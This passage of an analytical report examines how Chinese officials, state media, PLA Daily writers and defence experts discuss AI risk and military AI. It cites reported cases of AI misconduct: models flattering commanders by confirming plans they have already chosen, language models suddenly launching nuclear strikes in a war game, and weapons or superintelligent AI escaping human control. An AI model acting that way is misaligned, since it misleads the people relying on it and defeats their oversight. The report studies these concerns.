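Skeptics also write for foreign readers. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, published in *China Daily*, Dong (2025) of Tsinghua argues that countries and companies define AI risk in ways that suit them. Dong says American talk of "existential risks" presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Dong still wants practical safeguards, but does not believe a single global agreement on AI risk is achievable or necessary. *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper, would have had little reason to print this if it were trying to convince foreigners that China is alarmed about AI.

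### The experts and the officials at Wuzhen

The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, brings officials, companies and foreign guests to Wuzhen every November. On November 8, 2025, its AI experts released the report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The report warns that AI could endanger strategic stability, international security "and even human survival," as quoted in *AI Safety in China #24*. It also proposes international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments or halt the use of a model.

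Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, so the report is not independent confirmation of what Zeng says. Five of the writing group's 14 members, including Zeng, came from institutes where he works, and seven more came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' university. The section on major global risks takes up about three of the report's roughly 35 pages. The opening survey of risks covers more familiar subjects, such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and export controls.

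The long list of contributors includes staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the website of *People's Daily* and CAICT. Sixteen days later, CAICT published its own report, which ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority. The two positions are compatible, because a danger can be both enormous and unlikely. The list also covers anyone who supplied text or comments, so being on it does not prove that a contributor agreed with the warning about human survival.

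Foreigners who read only the conference's English summary, on a China Daily website (2025), would not have seen that warning. The summary does not mention human survival. It names four challenges: responding to AI risks, balancing countries' different needs, coordinating the many groups involved and overcoming geopolitical obstacles.

The leaders' part of the conference was even further from the experts' concerns. Li Shulei, a Politburo member who heads the Propaganda Department, spoke at the opening. Concordia AI found that the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. News reports gave a similar impression. Fan (2025) began a report on the opening with the digital economy and a secure cyberspace, and CRI Online's *2025 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit Opens* (2025) started with Xi's decade-old idea of a "shared future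 in cyberspace."

Officials did discuss AI in the smaller sessions. According to China Daily (2025), the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, told a forum on frontier models that China would continue to prioritize AI development through 2030 and that innovation had to go together with responsibility.

The experts and the officials were at the same event, so a difference in audience can't explain why only the experts wrote about human survival. Rank explains it better. The event is also evidence against the skeptics' hypothesis, which predicts that officials will use events like Wuzhen to warn foreigners about catastrophe, because the officials there left that subject to scholars.

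Concordia thought the report might influence the CAC because the regulator is close to the conference. The CAC's Wang Lihong did warn of extreme loss of control ten months later, but the recent incidents with AI agents probably mattered more than a report from the previous year.

### A lawyer's case for a stop button

Zhou Hui, the legal scholar who wants a "safety valve" for suspending dangerous AI projects, led one of the two groups that drafted model AI laws. Zhou's journal essay cites AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence.

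However, the essay is mostly about China's AI rules, not catastrophe. Zhou complains that the rules are fragmented, weakly enforced and unclear about who is in charge. Zhou wants a comprehensive law that would promote development, prevent risks and stop AI from improperly increasing the power of companies and public bodies. Zhou also expects the law to give China more influence over global rules, which Xi wants too.

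The state would gain the power to suspend projects only after that law passed. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. The essay is therefore better evidence of what a well-placed scholar can propose in print than of what the government intends. Still, Zhou's call in a Chinese academic journal for the state to be able to halt AI development goes further than anything in the leaders' speeches to foreigners.

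### Western warnings on Chinese websites

Chinese readers also encounter these ideas in translation. Calvin Duff's study for AI Frontiers examined how Chinese media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between the United States and China, and Dario Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, drew 13, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, on how states might deter one another, drew six.

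Duff estimates that more than a million people read about *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. That is a substantial audience for the subject but small for a country of China's size. Not all of the interest was in safety. Aschenbrenner's essay got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because his hedge fund had done well.

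Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. Since most of the articles took no position, "serious" is easier to defend than "sympathetic." A neutral summary shows that an editor expected readers to be interested, but not that the editor or the readers were persuaded.

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities." Duff thinks that individual editors and contributors probably made these choices without orders from the state. They evidently considered it dangerous to print criticism of the Party, but not warnings that AI might escape human control.

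This makes it less likely that the Propaganda Department has suppressed the subject as too alarming for the public. It also makes it harder to excuse official silence as obedience to a ban. State-affiliated organizations mostly ignored the essays, although people in China could read them freely. Duff found only two exceptions. The Paper, a state-owned news site, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*.

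## PLA Daily and China's statements on military AI

The engagement-oriented compilations contain almost nothing about military AI apart from Xi's remark to Joe Biden about nuclear weapons. But Chinese diplomats have discussed military AI at the UN for years, and the PLA writes about it constantly in its newspaper, *PLA Daily*.

Warnings about military AI can express different worries. AI may fail in battle, for example by mistaking a fishing boat for a warship. It may work as designed but react so fast that leaders have no time to stop a clash from becoming a war. Or it may escape human control and keep attacking after its operators have ordered it to stop. Chinese speakers recommend "human control" against all of these, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which danger a speaker had in mind.

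### What China tells other governments

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its position in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), and Chinese diplomats have repeated it since. The ministry asked countries, "especially major countries," not to seek absolute military advantage, and warned of miscalculation and escalating conflicts. It said that weapon systems must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. It didn't define human control, so a drone that picks its own targets might be acceptable if someone could switch it off.

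China shortened this to five principles in a 2025 submission to the UN, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The first is again that major powers should not pursue absolute advantage, misjudge one another or start an arms race. The second is human control of weapons. The submission omits the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, but it is only a few pages long and refers back to the 2021 paper, so the omission may not signal a change in position. China also asked that development and security be given equal weight, the formula Xi later used in the Chinese text of his WAIC keynote.

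On November 27, 2025, the government issued a white paper on arms control, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs carries in English. The government wants human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions," which comes closer than the earlier papers to a worry about machines acting on their own. It says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race." In the same sentence, it says China is advancing its "military intelligence," which here means forces that use AI, not espionage.

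In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) sees the white paper as a sign that Beijing intends to shape security norms in new fields. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang Tianjiao finds growing concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement," in which new technologies blur the line between traditional and modern warfare. The concern is about escalation, because a country that can't tell what kind of attack it faces may respond too strongly.

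In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI had become irreversible and that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

The main worry in these statements is escalation, and the proposed remedy is restraint, chiefly by whichever country is ahead. A rule against seeking absolute advantage barely constrains a military that is still catching up. But the diplomats don't hide that China is equipping its own forces with AI. A foreigner who read only the white paper's line about an arms race might mistake the paper for a promise to hold back, but reading it in full would prevent that.

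### The nuclear agreement and the unsigned declarations

In November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Peru and agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is the clearest limit on military AI that Xi has accepted, but it covers only the decision to fire, not the early-warning systems leaders would rely on to detect an attack. Neither side can check whether the other complies.

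Chinese specialists had raised the worry behind the agreement among themselves about two years or more before Xi discussed it with Biden. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for the Georgetown research center CSET, cites a Chinese journal article from between 2020 and 2022 on algorithms whose reasoning people can't follow. The article warned of the risks of using them in nuclear command or early warning. In May 2026 the Chinese and US leaders agreed to open a wider intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

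China has been less willing to sign documents drafted outside the UN. It endorsed the declaration of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, but not that of the second in 2024, and it stayed out of a separate declaration on military AI led by the United States. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of voluntary steps, but China and the United States did not. The list of endorsers in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, points out that the declaration was the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States supported. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that both countries also sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

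Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the foreign ministry's readout of the Spanish summit and summarizes an article by *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang. In the readout, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, asks all countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and says that China will develop military AI without joining a race. The readout doesn't explain why China refused to sign the declaration.

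Jin wrote that the declaration's principles were vague and could entrench Western dominance. Jin also wrote that China was catching up fast in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it independently. A reporter's analysis is not an authoritative text, and Jin attributed similar motives to Washington. Still, Chinese readers learned from the analysis that China wanted to keep its options open, which foreigners reading the readout would have had to guess.

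### Two lessons from the Iran war

The most dramatic warning for foreigners came from the defense ministry on March 11, 2026, when a reporter asked its spokesman Jiang Bin about American demands that AI companies allow unrestricted military use of their products, and about the use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow its Claude model to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare.

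In the ministry's bilingual transcript, Jiang answers that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies could lead to 技术失控, translated as "technological runaway," and could even make the American film *The Terminator* come true. Xi had used the same Chinese phrase with the Politburo about six weeks earlier. The ministry posted the answer on its WeChat account, so the *Terminator* line was also for a domestic audience. Xinhua left the line out of its English report, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The English transcript includes a clause about keeping all relevant weapon systems under human control, which the Chinese lacks.

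Jiang presented the danger of AI escaping control as a result of American choices, and he did not ask for new limits on the Chinese military.

Six weeks later, *PLA Daily* drew a different lesson from the same war. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026), a *South China Morning Post* report, summarizes the newspaper's April 23 commentary. Its writer considered the American and Israeli campaign the first to use AI at every stage, from analyzing intelligence to assessing the damage. The writer argued that the campaign had "demonstrated and validated" AI's military potential and that the PLA should therefore speed up its own work on AI. The uses listed in the commentary included logistics, electronic warfare, drone swarms and ways to disrupt an enemy's AI.

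The commentator wanted a "human in the loop," a person who must approve what the machine does, but also wanted munitions that could find their own way to a target despite electronic interference. The 2021 position paper requires that operators be able to suspend a weapon, which may be impossible once jamming has cut the link to it.

The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, because Jiang objected to unrestricted use and the commentator accepted one restriction. But they differ greatly in emphasis. Jiang presented the war to foreigners as a step toward disaster, while the commentator presented it to Chinese officers as a successful demonstration.

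### A year of military theory

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) helps show whether that commentary was unusual. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 (36 percent) discussed "intelligentization" (智能化), the PLA's term for building its forces around AI. Takagi identified four main uses of AI that the writers expected.

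| Expected use | Articles | What the writers hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Faster plans and predictions of how a battle will develop |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Swarms, surprise attacks from the deep sea and border patrols |
| Cognitive operations | 14 | Messages and disinformation tailored to each target |
| Situational awareness | 10 | Useful information from a flood of satellite and sensor data |

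Some writers expected AI to take over command decisions in stages. A language model would first answer commanders' questions about similar past wars, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions during the fighting. PLA Daily's articles on cognitive operations treat techniques such as deepfakes and targeted disinformation as an opportunity. In his 2026 essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using much the same techniques against China.

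The theorists also wrote about all three worries. On failure, they warned that camouflage and deception would corrupt the data an AI system learns from, that intercepted communications lack the labels that training requires, and that ChatGPT gives random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. On escalation, they thought unmanned weapons made unintended first strikes more likely, and that operations might move too fast for politicians to make decisions. On control, they feared that weapons could act against their operators' intentions or kill innocent people indiscriminately.

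Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, and that its writers make points similar to those in American articles. They favor military AI anyway because they expect it to create new forms of war, in which today's problems may no longer matter. Takagi mentions an analogy with the horse manure that covered London's streets in the early 20th century, a problem nobody solved but which disappeared when cars arrived. Takagi thinks one slogan sums up this outlook: first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

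Takagi's study covers a full year of articles, so it doesn't rely on hand-picked quotations. However, he counted the articles on each use of AI but not those on each danger, which he describes only as "many" or "some," so readers can't tell how often *PLA Daily* warned of runaway weapons. At one point he attributes the warning to a single article. The theorists' views are also weak evidence of what "the PLA" is aware of, since the officers who buy and test weapons may pay little attention to the theory page.

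### Why commanders stay in charge

On December 31, 2024, *PLA Daily* published another article on the limits of AI, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. The writer favored having "humans plan and AI executes." Machines could analyze data and suggest actions, the writer argued, but commanders had to make the final decisions because AI lacked originality and could not explain its reasoning or take responsibility.

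The article appeared six weeks after Xi's agreement with Biden, but the two address different problems. The agreement was about preventing nuclear war, while most of the article was about winning battles. The writer's concern was that AI is bad at strategy, not that it might rebel. Someone quoting both as Chinese support for human control could easily miss this difference.

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist in Tokyo, shows that this was a standing message. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of keywords. The number that explicitly left final authority over AI to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share with this message rose from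 about 5 percent to about 6 percent. This repetition is much better evidence of an official line than one essay, although a keyword search can misclassify individual articles.

In these articles, the usual reason for keeping humans in command was that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that writers defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. The message is still political, because officers who insist that machines can't replace them are also defending their own positions.

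Lim's counts also show how much the newspaper's writers worry about AI failing. About 340 articles linked AI to data quality or management. The annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 more in the first half of 2026. Some writers warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* described a newer kind of failure, in which AI models tell users what they want to hear (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). A model used in intelligence or war games might ignore alternatives and confirm a plan the commander had already chosen. The writer called this a "severe threat" and expected miscalculations, losses and collateral damage. Western AI companies also worry about sycophancy, so this is a rare case in which they and the army's newspaper could discuss the same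 fault in the same terms.

*PLA Daily*'s candor has limits. It prints complaints about officers who falsify reports, and the Central Military Commission warned against "fabricated training results" in its rules of late 2025. Xi's purge of senior commanders gives officers another reason to report only good news, and AI decision aids would learn from those reports. Lim searched in several ways for an article making this connection and found none. Either nobody in the PLA has noticed the problem or, more probably, nobody can print it, since the argument would blame Xi's own campaign.

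The navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, also published a series to help sailors understand AI in war after Xi told the 2022 Party Congress to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces." The title of one of its articles, *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang Long, 2024), refers to AI's limits as well as its uses.

### Two professors on AGI and war

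*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which filled a page of *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025, contains the clearest discussion of AI escaping control. Both writers work at China's National Defense University, where the PLA trains its top commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. In Chinese policy papers, the term for AGI can mean simply "general-purpose AI," but Rong and Hu used the English letters "AGI" and wrote about technology that equals or surpasses humans.

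Rong and Hu organized the article around questions, such as whether AGI will make war disappear. Some scholars hope it will, because countries often go to war after misjudging each other's strength. They agreed that AGI could reduce such mistakes, but thought accurate predictions might also make leaders overconfident. If AGI helps attackers more than defenders, striking first may be the best defense, and both sides would know it. Rong and Hu also expected countries that were behind to use immature AGI weapons. They mentioned an American experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks in a war game.

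On deterrence, Rong and Hu described a dilemma. AGI frightens a country's enemies much less if it isn't allowed to fire weapons, but allowing it lets machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. They also said that whether people could control an AGI that surpassed them was a question that deserved "deep reflection." They cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and research teams that doubted humans could supervise superintelligent AI.

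Yi Zeng expressed the same fear to *People's Daily* a year later, but this article appeared in a newspaper for soldiers. Its publication there is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese institutions discuss loss of control only for foreigners. However, the article is a signed essay, and much of its evidence comes from Western writers. It advises embracing AGI boldly while being cautious, strengthening oversight, and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. In an afterword, an editor, Ye Chaoyang, added that nobody can stop technology and that those who see its potential will be better placed to win.

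Rong and Hu gave at least as much space to first strikes, deterrence and the will to fight as they did to control. A report that favors engagement could therefore quote the passage on control accurately and still mislead its readers. The article also did not start a debate. Its English translator saw no follow-up in 2025 or 2026, when PLA writers turned to practical matters such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

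### Defense experts before ChatGPT and since

Bresnick's study for CSET covers an earlier period and articles written for more specialized readers. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely examined the 59, about 45 percent, that discussed barriers to developing or using it. PLA personnel wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote 16.

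Most of the barriers were reasons AI might not work. Writers from a naval academy complained that the military still kept some data on paper. Others pointed out that China had little combat data because it had not fought a war in more than four decades, and that exercises were too mild to replace it. Other barriers were poor sensors, communications that could break down and hackers who might poison the training data. Bresnick's illustrative table has eight entries on AI that can't explain its decisions and two on whether people can control it, but these counts show the balance only roughly.

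Most of the writers Bresnick cites also worried about escalation. They thought new technologies could undermine stability between nuclear powers, encourage preemptive strikes and start arms races. Experts in China therefore share the fear that Chinese diplomats express at the UN, which is evidence for the same-story hypothesis. But the experts responded differently from the diplomats. At least one explicitly urged caution, but most favored developing the weapons and recommended technical fixes, such as algorithms that need less data and networks that keep working after an attack.

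Ding and Jiang (2025) combine both responses in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a later article in a Chinese journal. Jiang is the same Jiang Tianjiao who explained the white paper to foreigners. Ding and Jiang argue that American military AI makes a preemptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely. They advise China to greatly improve its own AI combat power, but also to promote global rules and look for common ground with Washington.

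Bresnick's experts wrote in 2022 or earlier, before language models such as ChatGPT were widely available, so they had little reason to worry that AI would agree with commanders too readily. Most also believed that the United States was ahead. Lim summarizes a March 2026 analysis of thousands of PLA procurement requests by Bresnick and two colleagues. They found China further along than most observers assumed, with prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and tracking submarines. They also suggested that China's leaders might want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps, which is the opposite of what *PLA Daily* recommends.

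The doubts about reliability have lasted. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers for RAND. They found that the PLA wants AI mainly to strengthen its "kill chains," the steps from finding a target to hitting it. They also found that many decision-makers are starting to see that connecting everything will create weaknesses an enemy can exploit.

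### Restraint or better AI

| Texts | Main worry | Other worries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats and the white paper, 2021–2026 | Escalation | Unreliable systems, weapons without human control | Restraint by major powers and rules made at the UN |
| Defense ministry, March 2026 | Loss of control | Ethics, American dominance | Limits on military AI, with the United States as the example |
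| *PLA Daily* theory articles, 2023 | Failure in battle | Escalation, weapons that act against orders | Human oversight and new forms of war |
| *PLA Daily* on commanders, 2024 | Failure in battle | Nobody to hold responsible | Humans decide and AI assists |
| *PLA Daily* on AGI, 2025 | Escalation | Loss of control, immature weapons | Study, oversight and readiness for a surprise attack |
| *PLA Daily* on sycophancy, 2026 | Failure in battle | Strategic miscalculation | Action against the flattery |
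| Defense experts, 2020–2022 | Failure in battle | Escalation, some loss of control | Better data, sensors and algorithms |

Takagi's counts don't cover dangers, so the 2023 entry is based on the greater detail he gives about technical failures. Lim's figures on data quality also support that entry.

The two groups propose different remedies partly because they worry about different things. An army can make an unreliable system more reliable by itself, but it needs the other side's cooperation to prevent an arms race. The groups also have different jobs, since diplomats negotiate with other governments while a military newspaper deals with the PLA's internal problems, such as its paper records. But even on escalation, where both groups agree about the danger, the diplomats ask for restraint while the specialists also want China to be stronger, which supports the ranking hypothesis.

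Xi's own instructions to the military favor development. On July 30, 2026, 13 days after telling foreign guests at WAIC that humans must always control AI, he led a Politburo study session on military modernization. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he called for greater military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system." The five-year plan adopted in March also prioritizes AI-based warfare, according to Janes, a defense publisher. The readout of the session mentions rigorous testing and the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, but not loss of control or human decisions, though Xi may have raised those subjects in the room. Xinhua published his instructions in English the next day, so the government wasn't hiding them from the foreigners who had heard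 him at WAIC.

None of the domestic texts in the table calls for the PLA to give up a particular weapon. The closest they come to restraint is insisting on a human in the loop, and that position still appears mostly in newspapers and speeches. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had not released official guidance on how AI fits into its plans for war. A published order specifying which decisions Chinese units may not leave to a machine would be stronger evidence of restraint than more articles about commanders.
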